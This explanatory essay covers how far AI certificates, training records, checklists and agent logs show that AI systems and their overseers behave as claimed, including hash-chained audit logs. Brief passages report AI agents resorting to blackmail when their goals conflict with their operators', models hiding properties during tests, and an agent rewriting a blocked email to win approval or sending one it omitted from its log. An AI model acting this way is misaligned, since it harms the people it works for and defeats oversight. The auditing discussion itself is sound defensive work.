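Every AI management certificate has a scope statement, which is often its most informative sentence. Suppose the hypothetical employer's software vendor sends a certificate with this scope: "The AI management system for the development and maintenance of Product A at the Dublin office, in the role of AI producer, under statement of applicability 2.1."

The first few words of the scope show that the certifier assessed a management system. Product A appears only because the vendor runs its work on Product A through that system. A product's name in the scope doesn't mean the certification body tested the product.

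The rest of the sentence narrows the certificate further. The certificate doesn't cover the vendor's work on Product B, which scores video interviews, even if the employer bought that product too. It also doesn't cover retraining of the model by a team in another city. "Development and maintenance" doesn't include the employer's choice of a cut-off score, although that choice determines how many applicants the software rejects.

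Companies can seek certification as producers, providers or users of AI. This vendor is certified as a producer, so its certificate provides no evidence about human oversight at the employer, such as whether reviewers open the rejected applications. To provide that evidence, the employer would need its own certificate as a user, with the hiring process in scope. Even then, the auditors might have looked at only a few reviews.

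The last item refers to another document, the statement of applicability. A careful customer would ask for it and look for the controls that matter for hiring, such as event logs and the assessment of impacts on individuals. If the vendor decided that one of these didn't apply to Product A, it should be able to explain why.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that when major risks fall outside an assessment's scope, customers may mistake its limited findings for a broader endorsement of the system. Desai heads the firm where Tamura and Sigman work, which sells such assessments.

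### Why the EU wanted a different standard

The EU's AI Act treats AI systems as products that have to meet legal requirements. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes what standards would have to contain to support the law. It concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 isn't aligned with the Act in its objectives or approach, though some of its clauses could be useful.

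Part of the JRC's argument is that international standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the AI Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. These interests can diverge. If the hypothetical employer's software wrongly rejects 200 qualified applicants but leaves enough good ones to fill every job, the employer loses very little, even though those 200 people have lost a chance at a job.

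This objection is weaker against ISO/IEC 42001 than against some other standards. It requires an AI impact assessment, and its controls include assessing effects on individuals and groups. An employer that did this properly would have to consider the 200 applicants, but would not have to keep their number below any particular limit.

The JRC's other argument, which is harder to answer, is that a standard for the AI Act should set requirements for AI systems, in terms clear enough for someone to verify whether a system meets them. The JRC says providers should show through testing, with suitable metrics and thresholds, that their measures against risk are effective. For human oversight, it says standards should define how to test whether the measures prevent or reduce harm. A vendor that instructs customers to review rejections would therefore also have to find out whether people who follow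 the instructions catch the software's mistakes, much as Wilson and colleagues did in their hiring experiment.

The JRC's earlier *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration partially covered the Act's requirements, and that dedicated European standards were already planned for many of the gaps.

One of the European standards, EN 18286:2026, is now finished. Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that "quality" in the draft, then called prEN 18286, means compliance with the AI Act. In ordinary quality management, the word has more to do with satisfying customers, who in this case are the employers, not the applicants. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted the final version on 12 July 2026. It became applicable on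 14 October, after the European Commission published a decision on it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives a standard legal effect under the Act. The Commission first reviews whether a standard accurately reflects the law, according to its *General FAQ*.

EN 18286 is still a standard for management systems, so it is of limited help to a customer who wants to know how a particular system performs, although CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), includes the claim that it "changes everything". It supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC describes it as one of the first in a larger set of standards on matters such as risk management, cybersecurity and logging. A vendor could therefore follow EN 18286 and still have to show by other means that its model is accurate and robust.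 The standard is also written for organisations that provide AI systems, so it wouldn't settle whether the hypothetical employer's own staff review anything.

### What management systems catch

Management systems can still catch failures that no single test would. A test covers one version of a system, on the inputs someone thought to include. Suppose a vendor's model passes a thorough bias test for warehouse jobs in January, and in June the sales team starts offering it to hospitals that are hiring nurses. The January result is still correct, but it doesn't cover the new use, and more warehouse test cases wouldn't have helped. The vendor needed a list of its systems with their approved uses, a rule that a new use requires a new test, and a manager with the authority to delay the sale.

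Complaints can reveal failures too. NIST's Measure 3.3 calls for processes that let users and affected communities report problems and appeal outcomes. If forty applicants with foreign degrees complain about being rejected, a working complaints procedure may help the vendor discover a fault that none of its testers had imagined, instead of leaving the complaints unanswered.

The JRC accepts much of this reasoning. Its researchers want standards to cover the whole life of an AI product and quality management to include robust monitoring after the product is on the market. But they reject a management standard that has the wrong objectives and no clear connection to the product.

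Management measures can also reduce the harm from faults that tests miss. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model that hides a property during a test produces the same results as a model without it. They also cite research on AI agents that resort to blackmail when their goals conflict with those of the people they work for. Operational controls on escalation substantially reduced the rate of blackmail, though the agents' underlying tendency remained.

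These are good reasons to run a management system, but they are reasons to trust a certificate only if certified companies catch more failures than others. Neither Tamura nor Sigman gives any figures on this. A simple comparison of certified and uncertified companies might not settle the question, since careful companies are probably more likely to apply for a certificate.

### Schemes that add tests

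Some schemes combine checks of an organisation's documents with tests of its AI system. In Singapore's AI Verify, a company runs technical tests and fills in a checklist. Seth and Sankarapu describe its design as moving from a principle to a test to a questionnaire. For a hiring tool, the principle might be fairness, the test might compare how often the tool rejects men and women with similar qualifications, and the company might explain in the questionnaire who chose that comparison and why.

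Test results and process descriptions are more convincing together. A test result of "4% difference" means little unless the reader knows which applicants were in the test data and who decided that 4% was acceptable. A description of a careful fairness process is equally unconvincing without the test result.

Seth and Sankarapu rated seven laws and frameworks, including AI Verify and parts of the AI Act, by whether independent verifiers could get the access needed to check the claims involved. Only AI Verify received their best rating, and only for some of its claims. They think testing a system's outputs is enough to check robustness and limits on bias, but can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives or doesn't deceive its users. The ratings depend partly on their judgement of what access a verifier should expect in practice, but on this evidence AI Verify seems better suited to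 a résumé scorer, where bias is a central worry, than to an agent that acts for hours without supervision.

AIUC-1 is a certification scheme for AI agents. In 2026, the accountants' institute AICPA and AIUC, the company behind the scheme, announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2 reports. SOC 2 has no requirements specific to AI, as Sigman notes, so a company could have a clean report without anyone testing how its agent behaves. AIUC-1 is meant to add that testing. Desai describes the combination as established assurance practices plus technical testing of agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter.

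Quarterly retesting also handles updates better than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, which doesn't require the certifier to test any version of the agent. If a company changes its agent every month, quarterly tests would cover 12 of the 36 versions over three years, and a harmful change could go unnoticed for up to three months. Testing after every major change would reduce that risk further, if the company reports its changes to the tester.

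The schemes also differ in who does the assessment. A company can fill in AI Verify's checklist itself, so a reader should treat the result as internal evidence unless somebody else has repeated the tests. With AIUC-1, the company pays an outside assessor, and the reader has to ask how independent that assessor is. Desai gives the example of a firm that evaluates safety controls it helped to design. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, large AI developers agreed to bring in outside auditors or evaluators, but Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments or what independence requires.

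The hypothetical employer would get more use from a recent fairness result for the exact version of the scoring model it uses, with a description of the test data, than from any of these certificates. The firm in Zhao's example has an agent that sends emails, so quarterly tests of whether the agent can be tricked into sending an attachment without permission would better suit it. Both organizations would still need separate evidence about their own staff.

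## Do training certificates and completed checklists show that people do the work?

The software vendor's certificates don't cover the hypothetical employer's own reviewers. To show that the reviewers do their job, the employer will probably send a list of completed courses and some filled-in checklists. Researchers have tested how well such records predict what people do in fields such as cybersecurity, where they can count clicks on fake emails, and surgery, where hospitals count deaths and infections.

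### What a training record leaves out

In The Regulatory Review, Loglisci distinguishes a training record from institutional capacity because effective training is cumulative and depends on sequence, repetition, supervision and adaptation to the job. The typical record contains only a date, a course title, an instructor and a list of names.

Loglisci still considers the records indispensable, partly because organisations need them to track requirements and coordinate courses. But according to Loglisci, investigators looking into incidents in healthcare, transport and public safety have sometimes found organisational failures even though staff had completed the required training. The essay doesn't name any of these cases or estimate how common they are.

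Loglisci proposes reading existing records more carefully, without demanding more of them. That would help an inspector who reads too much into a class list. But names and dates can't show whether a reviewer will notice a wrongly rejected applicant, however carefully the inspector reads them. Someone has to collect different evidence, and the kind needed depends on the claim.

| Claim about the reviewers | Evidence it needs | How the evidence can mislead |
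|---|---|---|
| They attended the course | Names, dates and content, confirmed by someone other than the attendee | A video playing in an open browser tab counts as attendance |
| They know what the course taught | A scored test, repeated some months later | People can know the right answer and not act on it |
| They work differently because of it | Their decisions on real or realistic cases, compared with those of untrained colleagues | Easier cases after the course look like improvement |
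| The employer wrongly rejects fewer people | Error rates before and after, compared with a similar group that had no course | An update to the software can cause the same drop |

### Phishing training at a hospital

Research on cybersecurity training provides evidence on all four claims. Much of it concerns phishing, in which attackers send emails that trick people into opening harmful links or giving away passwords. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, studied staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre in California. All full-time employees there must take an online security course every year, and attendance records showed that an average of 83.7% were up to date during the study.

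Ho and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people scored higher on security quizzes right after training but fell back to their old level within four to five months. In one study, the gain disappeared after a month. A certificate valid for a year could therefore outlast the knowledge by many months.

To measure behaviour, the medical centre sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. It randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked on the link saw a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and it either gave general advice or explained the email the employee had fallen for. Employees in the fifth group, the control, saw only an error message if they clicked.

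The training pages lowered the odds of a later click by 9.5%. On average, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower, or about 17 fewer clicks per 1,000 emails. The choice of email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. If a company sent the vacation email before a course and the password email after it, clicks would fall by 94% even if the course taught nothing. This is why Ho and colleagues insist on a control group, which they say organisations rarely include.

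The analysis of the annual course comes closest to testing the training record itself. Employees who had finished the course within the past month clicked about as often as those who hadn't taken it for over a year, so completion dates wouldn't have helped an auditor predict who was likely to click. However, the medical centre didn't randomise the annual course, and the data excluded anyone it had never assigned to take it. The comparison by date would have missed a permanent benefit that everyone gained from taking the course the first time, although the fading quiz scores make such a benefit unlikely.

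Records of completed training pages were also hard to interpret. Employees completed a page by clicking a button at the end, which they did in 24% of sessions. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Among employees assigned to interactive pages, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who hadn't. But among those assigned to static pages, each additional completed session was associated with 18.5% higher odds. This may be partly because only people who keep clicking on phishing links get to complete several sessions, though the researchers adjusted for earlier failures and suspect that the static format contributed. Whatever the cause, a file that records only "completed" would not show whether an employee had the training associated with fewer later clicks or the training associated with more.

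Evidence on whether training improves results is more limited. Ho and colleagues cite a study of 7,089 Korean organisations, which found that those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Organisations that invest in training probably also invest in better email filters, so the training may not be the cause.

Laboratory studies have found larger benefits from phishing training. Ho and colleagues think this is mainly because volunteers in a laboratory often read the material for several minutes (15 in one study), while employees with other work to do close the page. In a similar experiment with about 14,000 employees of another organisation, the trained group did worse than the control group. A smaller follow-up by the same researchers found a slight benefit, but people who received only an email warning them about the consequences of failing again did just as well.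 Much of the effect of such training may therefore come from the reminder rather than from what the course teaches.

### Trained physicians with wrong AI advice

Hospital staff who click on a phishing link are usually busy with something else, whereas the hypothetical employer's reviewers are supposed to be looking for errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a closer comparison, a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, including how to evaluate AI output critically.

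Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Assessors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians offered error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). That gap is averaged over all six cases, including the three for which both groups were offered correct advice. If the errors lowered scores only on the other three cases, the gap on those was about 28 points.

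All 44 physicians could have shown an auditor the same training record, but they were still susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of relevant training. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course helped, and untrained physicians might have done even worse.

Wrong AI suggestions can also mislead experienced people. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't estimate error rates in clinics.

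Results like these are a problem for laws and company policies that rely on human oversight. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, write that current legislation doesn't define what adequate supervision requires or what competencies overseers need. They argue that people won't always be able to challenge poor AI decisions, which is a major obstacle to the oversight that policymakers want. When the employer's managers wrote "a trained reviewer checks every rejection", they assumed that the reviewer could challenge a poor decision, but they probably never measured this ability.

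The EU AI Act addresses automation bias partly by requiring that an overseer "remain aware" of the possible tendency to rely too much on a system's output (quoted in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). A course can teach people about this tendency, and a training record can document that it did. But a reviewer may know about automation bias and still rely too much on the system.

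Training also can't make oversight effective on its own. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the effectiveness of human oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. Training mainly improves the overseer. Suppose the employer's software drops an applicant's foreign degree when it summarizes the résumé for reviewers. Even the best-trained reviewer couldn't tell from the summary that the degree was missing.

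### When people get better at checking AI

Some recent experiments are more encouraging. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) compared 76 pupils who attended a two-hour workshop in a French middle school with 40 who didn't. Workshop pupils learned how language models work and fail, and practised judging prompts and answers on topics unrelated to the later test.

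Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with the help of a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, but half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils from the workshop accepted 51.5% of the incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. After accepting one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct, and their final answers were modestly better.

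This is evidence of changed conduct, which a training record can't provide. It isn't conclusive, because the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than pupils at random, and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test. Nobody knows whether the effect would last a year, or whether recruiters would respond like 14-year-olds. The workshop had pupils practise checking AI output, and a training record that described such exercises would be more informative than one that listed only "AI literacy, two hours".

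A short warning can reduce the harm from faulty AI advice without removing it. Vicente and Matute ran three experiments, with 616 participants in total, in which people classified fictional tissue samples with advice from an AI system that made systematic errors. Participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when the researchers emphasised the system's risk of error than when they emphasised its accuracy. A general warning about AI errors and biases also made people less likely to adopt the system's bias in their own later decisions. In the third experiment, people with AI support still made more errors than people who worked without it.

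In 2026, an employer could also build the warning into its software. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and six cases, in which three of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups had AI training, so this gain came from what they saw on the screen. An auditor assessing how well people oversee an AI system should therefore check what the software shows them as well as who attended the training. However, the traffic light could stay green if the other three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

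*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that feedback matters more than experience with a system for learning whether to trust it. Participants answered reasoning questions, discussed some of them with an AI adviser and could then change their answers. Some advisers were always right and others were always wrong. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable adviser 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the unreliable adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

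Hiring reviewers, like the participants without feedback, mostly don't find out whether their decisions were right. An employer can find out that it hired a poor candidate, but it rarely finds out that it rejected a good one, because that person goes to work somewhere else. A reviewer could check rejections for five years and never learn which ones were wrong. Exercises with known answers could provide this feedback.

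Supervisors may be able to supply some of it too, as Loglisci would expect. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) compares two studies of medical students. In one, 372 students used AI tools for a year under senior clinicians' supervision, and those who engaged with the tools more later reported better AI literacy and critical thinking. In the other, a randomised trial with 111 unsupervised students, those given misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than those without AI. Ong and colleagues suggest that supervision may explain the difference. But the first study relied on students' self-reports, so it doesn't show that supervised students caught more errors.

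Higher test scores after a course don't necessarily show that the course worked. In *Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence* (2026), 326 physicians took a test, attended a 1.5-hour online course on using AI and then took a similar test. Their average score rose from 56.9% to 77.6%, and the pass rate rose from 6.4% to 58.6%. But they could use GPT-4 only in the second test, so the AI's answers may account for most or all of the gain. To measure the course's effect, the researchers would have needed a comparison group that used GPT-4 in the second test without taking the course.

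People's confidence after training is also poor evidence that they do the work. In Clerc and colleagues' study, pupils' questionnaire answers about their own AI use and thinking habits didn't reliably predict how they behaved. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. They readily noticed faults that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent faults that passed the automatic checks, and were often highly confident when they missed them. Many did check the code, but with generic checks that couldn't reveal the fault, so they would have looked like engaged reviewers in a log of their activity.

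### Why surgical checklists worked in some hospitals and not others

Completed checklists have a better reputation than training certificates, largely because of results in surgery. In 2008, the World Health Organization (WHO) published a 19-item surgical safety checklist for teams to go through in the operating theatre. *Utilization of surgical safety checklists by urological surgeons in Germany* recounts that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% in eight hospitals around the world after they introduced it. *Surgical checklists* cites another study in which deaths in emergency surgery fell by 62%.

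Later results were less consistent. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies of the checklist. In a British study of 965 orthopaedic procedures, deaths went from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but neither change was statistically significant. In an American study of 6,935 operations, deaths went from 0.9% to 1.0% and wound infections from 3.13% to 2.96%, again with no significant change. But infections after colorectal surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%.

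These findings can all be true. The British study was so small that it could easily have missed even a large benefit. If it had about as many procedures before the checklist as after it, there were roughly nine deaths in the first period and eight in the second. The American study compared infection rates in seven surgical specialties. Even if the checklist had no effect, at least one of seven independent comparisons would have a 30% chance of being significant at the 5% level (1 − 0.95^7). The colorectal result could therefore be due to chance, but it could also be real, since colorectal patients had by far the most infections to prevent.

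The early successes may also overstate the checklist's effect. A before-and-after study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of everything else the hospital improved that year. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* reports that all 13 studies it reviewed used convenience samples, which are chosen because they are easy to get. Hospitals that volunteer to try a checklist probably take it more seriously than those required to adopt it.

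How teams use the checklist could explain much of the remaining difference. *Surgical checklists* notes that implementation of the checklist sometimes falls short. A team that stops, reads out the items and waits for answers can discover that it is about to operate on the wrong knee, but if a nurse ticks all 19 boxes after the operation, it is too late to prevent that mistake. Both teams' forms would look the same, so a hospital could report near-perfect completion and see no benefit. The hospital needs someone in the room to see how its teams use the checklist.

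### What carries over to AI checklists

A team completes an AI release checklist before putting a system or a new version into use. On a fairness checklist, the team records whether it has looked for unequal effects on different groups of people. Both can fail in the same way as a surgical checklist, and deadlines make this more likely. *Impact of surgical checklist and its completion on complications and mortality* reports that some healthcare workers objected to using the checklist in urgent operations because it might cause delays. A software team that has promised customers a release on Friday might object for the same reason.

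The size of the benefit in surgery doesn't carry over to AI risk management. Surgical checklists mostly list quick, concrete actions. To help prevent operations on the wrong body part, for example, staff check the patient's details, mark the site and pause before the operation starts, and everyone in the room can see whether they do. A question such as "Has the team considered the effects on older applicants?" requires a judgement, and a team could honestly answer yes after a two-minute conversation or a three-month study.

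Hospitals also find out fairly soon whether a patient has died or has an infection, so they can test whether a checklist works. An employer doesn't learn which of its rejections were wrong, so it could complete a fairness checklist before every update for years without learning whether the checklist had prevented any unfair rejections.

Timing also matters, because a surgical team uses its checklist minutes before the risky step, while an AI team may complete its form weeks before the release, when the model can still change. That one form then covers thousands of decisions rather than a single patient.

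AI checklists could be stronger evidence than surgical ones in one respect. A tester can often check a recorded bias test by rerunning it on the same model version and data, whereas nobody can repeat an operation to check the form. This works only if the checklist identifies the version, the data and the result.

### How to make the records stronger

The employer could start by replacing attendance lists with scored exercises. Reviewers would get a batch of applications that the software has supposedly rejected. Some would be planted errors, such as a fictional applicant who clearly meets the criteria but has a low score. The training record would show how many of these errors each reviewer caught, which is direct evidence of ability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends that overseers' training include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

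The batch also needs correct rejections, or a reviewer could get a perfect score by overturning everything. The errors should be as subtle as the software's real ones, since participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study easily found the visible failures but missed the silent ones. Reviewers should also learn the right answers afterwards, because participants in Jones and colleagues' study learned whom to distrust only when they had this feedback.

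A single reviewer's score is only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 56% to 94%. The employer could get a much better estimate for the whole team by combining all its reviewers' results. It should also repeat the exercise a few times a year, because training gains fade, and after every major software update, because a new version may make different mistakes.

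Reviewers who know they are taking a test will probably concentrate harder than usual. The employer can avoid this by planting test cases in their normal work, as UC San Diego Health did with its fake emails. Employees there knew that these exercises happened but not when, and the medical centre assured them that the results wouldn't affect their employment. The employer would have to keep planted applications from reaching a hiring manager. It should also avoid altering real applications, because a reviewer who missed the change might reject a real applicant.

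Another useful record is the override rate, which is the share of the software's rejections that reviewers overturn. A rate of zero over thousands of cases is a bad sign unless the software is nearly perfect. Other values are hard to interpret without further evidence. Call the share of rejections that are wrong *e*, the share of wrong rejections that reviewers overturn *h*, and the share of correct rejections that they overturn *f*. The override rate *o* is then:

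*o* = *e* × *h* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Two employers with very different reviewers can have almost the same override rate:

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections per month | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Wrong rejections (*e*) | 150 (5%) | 600 (20%) |
| Wrong rejections that reviewers overturn (*h*) | 120 (80%) | 120 (20%) |
| Correct rejections that reviewers overturn (*f*) | about 29 (1%) | 24 (1%) |
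| Override rate (*o*) | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| Wrong rejections that remain | 30 | 480 |

Planted cases let an auditor tell these employers apart, because they provide estimates of *h* and *f*. The auditor can then rearrange the formula to estimate how often the software is wrong:

*e* = (*o* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

For Employer B, this is (4.8% − 1%) / (20% − 1%), or 20%. The estimate assumes that reviewers treat planted errors like real ones. It also becomes very unstable if *h* is close to *f*. In that case, reviewers overturn correct rejections about as often as wrong ones, so their reviews do almost nothing to correct the software.

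Override rates also depend on what happens to people who override. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that overriding not harm reviewers' careers, as it could where managers judge them by how many cases they complete. If an override takes ten minutes to justify and an approval takes one click, a low override rate may reflect the workload more than the quality of the software.

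The employer or its auditor could check completed checklists by observing a sample of the meetings in which a team fills them in. If all 20 forms from those meetings are fully ticked, but the team discussed every item in only 12 of the meetings, the auditor can roughly estimate how many other fully ticked forms reflect a full discussion. The true share could be lower, because teams may be more careful when they are observed.

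The employer can also rewrite checklist items so that a tick isn't enough. For example, it could replace "Have you tested for bias?" with fields for the difference in rejection rates between groups in the latest test, the version tested, the person who ran the test, and the difference that would have stopped the release. A team that hasn't run the test would have to leave the fields blank or invent a number, and an auditor can check an invented number by asking for the test data.

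The employer should keep a record of the releases that a checklist delayed or stopped. If a team has completed the form for 50 updates and never held one back, either every update was ready or nobody uses the form to make decisions. The employer could find out which by submitting an update with a missing test result and seeing whether anyone refuses to approve it.

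## What records allow a policy to be checked against an AI system's actions?

To check an AI system's actions against a policy, an auditor needs records of those actions. Planted cases and override rates instead measure how well people supervise the system. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, but as Zhao points out, it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim. The problem is hardest with AI agents, because the only record may be the agent's own log.

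### From a policy sentence to a checkable claim

In Zhao's example, a firm whose agent emails documents states that "a person approves every external email". An auditor can't test that sentence because it doesn't give a period, define approval or identify any records. Zhao rewrites it to claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm from 1 to 31 March 2026 met version 3 of policy P-7, which requires a person to approve a permission for that recipient and file before the agent sends the email.

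Three systems keep records that bear on this claim. The agent logs what it did and which permission it relied on. An authorisation server, which issues the permissions, logs who approved which recipient and file, and when. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which logs where each email went and what was attached. The auditor needs the authorisation server's log to check whether anyone approved an email and the gateway's log to check whether the agent sent it.

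The auditor and the firm should also agree on a decision rule before anyone reads the logs. Under Zhao's rule, the claim is *contradicted* if the records show that even one email broke P-7. It is *supported* only if evidence shows that the records cover every email in scope and that every one met the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record. Without an agreed rule, a firm that discovers an unapproved email could argue that a click in the agent's chat window had always counted as approval.

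This method works only for some policies. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, whose framework Zhao extends, limit themselves to rules that a machine can check, such as "this tool requires prior user approval". That excludes a rule against disclosing anything that could identify a customer, because applying it requires judgement about what each email reveals. Nian and colleagues also prove that if a machine-checkable rule depends on a field the log doesn't have, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied. For example, a log with no field for the approver can't show that a person approved an action, however many entries it has.

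Some legal duties can be written as rules that software checks against an AI agent's activity. *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) does this for four principles of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law: consent, purpose limitation, data minimisation and the right to erasure. *AudAgent* (2025) describes a tool that compares an agent's handling of data with a written privacy policy.

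However, a translation can be narrower than the original policy. AudAgent measures how long an agent has kept an email address by comparing the time the agent collected it with the times the address later reappears in the agent's activity. This measure would miss an address that the agent stored for years without using.

### One month of emails

Zhao invented the firm's emails to illustrate the method. Before the auditor opens any log, the only evidence is the agent's settings, which include an approval step and let the agent email any address. Settings show only what an agent could do, so the auditor can't yet tell whether the claim about March is true. The logs then show the following about four emails.

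| Email | Agent's log | Authorisation server's log | Mail gateway's log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | Sent under a named permission | A user had approved that permission | Delivered to the approved recipient with the approved file | Met P-7 |
| tx-23 | Sent after a click in the agent's chat window | Complete, with no permission for this email | Delivered outside the firm | Broke P-7 |
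| tx-31 | Names no permission | Lost for that hour | Doesn't record approvals | Undecidable |
| An extra email | No entry | No matching permission | Delivered from the agent's account | Undecidable |

For tx-19, the server logged the approval at 10:02:11 and the gateway logged the delivery at 10:02:15. The gateway also computed the attachment's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, and this matched the hash in the permission. These records show that the email was approved before it was delivered and that its attachment was the approved file. To support the claim for the whole month, the auditor would have to check every other delivery in the same way.

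Email tx-23 alone contradicts the claim, because the claim covers every email. This finding depends on the server's log being complete, since a missing entry might record the permission for that email.

The auditor can't count tx-31 as a violation because the firm lost that hour of the server's log when it moved its storage, so the auditor can't tell whether anybody approved the email. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate fault. If customers treated "undecidable" as a pass, a firm that had sent unapproved emails would be better off losing its logs than keeping them.

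The gateway recorded four emails with attachments, but the agent's log contained only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account. Zhao suggests checking whether the gateway recorded which program connected to it.

The example shows how the verdicts work but can't be used to measure how often auditors would reach the right one. Zhao proposes testing this by planting known violations, deleting some of the records and scoring the auditors' verdicts, but hasn't run the test yet.

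### Why the agent's own log isn't enough

Zhao sets three conditions for supporting a claim about an agent: an independent record of its actions, an approval tied to each action, and a check for completeness that is separate from the check for tampering.

The argument for an independent record rests on a comparison of two possible versions of March. In one, the agent sends two approved emails. In the other, it also sends a third that nobody approved and leaves it out of its log. The agent's log is identical in both versions, so an auditor who reads only that log must give the same verdict in both. Since "supported" and "contradicted" would each be wrong in one version, the auditor can only answer "undecidable". The gateway's log lets the auditor tell the versions apart because it includes the third email if the agent sent it.

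Zhao assumes that the gateway's log is accurate and that the team running the agent can't alter it. Even then, the gateway is independent of the agent but not of the firm, whose own IT department exports the log. An auditor using the PCAOB's ranking would treat the gateway's log as internal evidence, though better than the agent's own log.

The approval also has to cover the particular action. In the case of tx-23, the agent recorded that somebody using the account had clicked to confirm, which doesn't establish that a person approved this recipient and this file. Munoz (2026) drafts a stricter format for internet software in *Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions*. One signed record identifies the exact request the system authorised, and a paired record identifies the request it sent, so an auditor could check whether they match. Zhao thinks approving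 each email separately may invite automation bias. This format doesn't require that, because an auditor can also check each email against a batch approval.

A record of an approval can mislead an auditor if the log leaves out what came before it. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an email, is blocked, rewrites the email and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the approved version, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed a problem or found a way around the policy.

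### What hash chains and signatures prove

Software vendors often describe their logs as tamper-evident, which usually means that the log uses a hash chain. In the version in *aiAuthZ* (2026), the software computes a hash for each entry from the previous entry's hash, the entry's number and its contents:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, *n*, *e*ₙ)

Here *e*ₙ is the content of entry *n* and H is the hash function. If someone edits entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the one that went into entry 41. A verifier who recomputes the chain from the start will find the mismatch.

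The hash chain doesn't stop someone who fully controls the log from editing an entry and recomputing every later hash. Deleting the latest entries is even easier. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so a log missing its last hundred entries still passes verification. To detect this, the verifier needs the latest hash and the number of entries from someone outside the operator's control.

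A digital signature shows which key signed an entry and that the entry hasn't changed since. But a firm that holds the key can rewrite the chain of entries and sign it again.

Crosby and Wallach argued in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) that a log is tamper-evident only if somebody audits it often. In their design, the logger signs a summary of the whole log after each new entry, and auditors collect these summaries and demand proof that they are consistent. Proving that one event is in a log of 80 million might take 800 MB of data with an ordinary hash chain, but takes 3 KB with their design.

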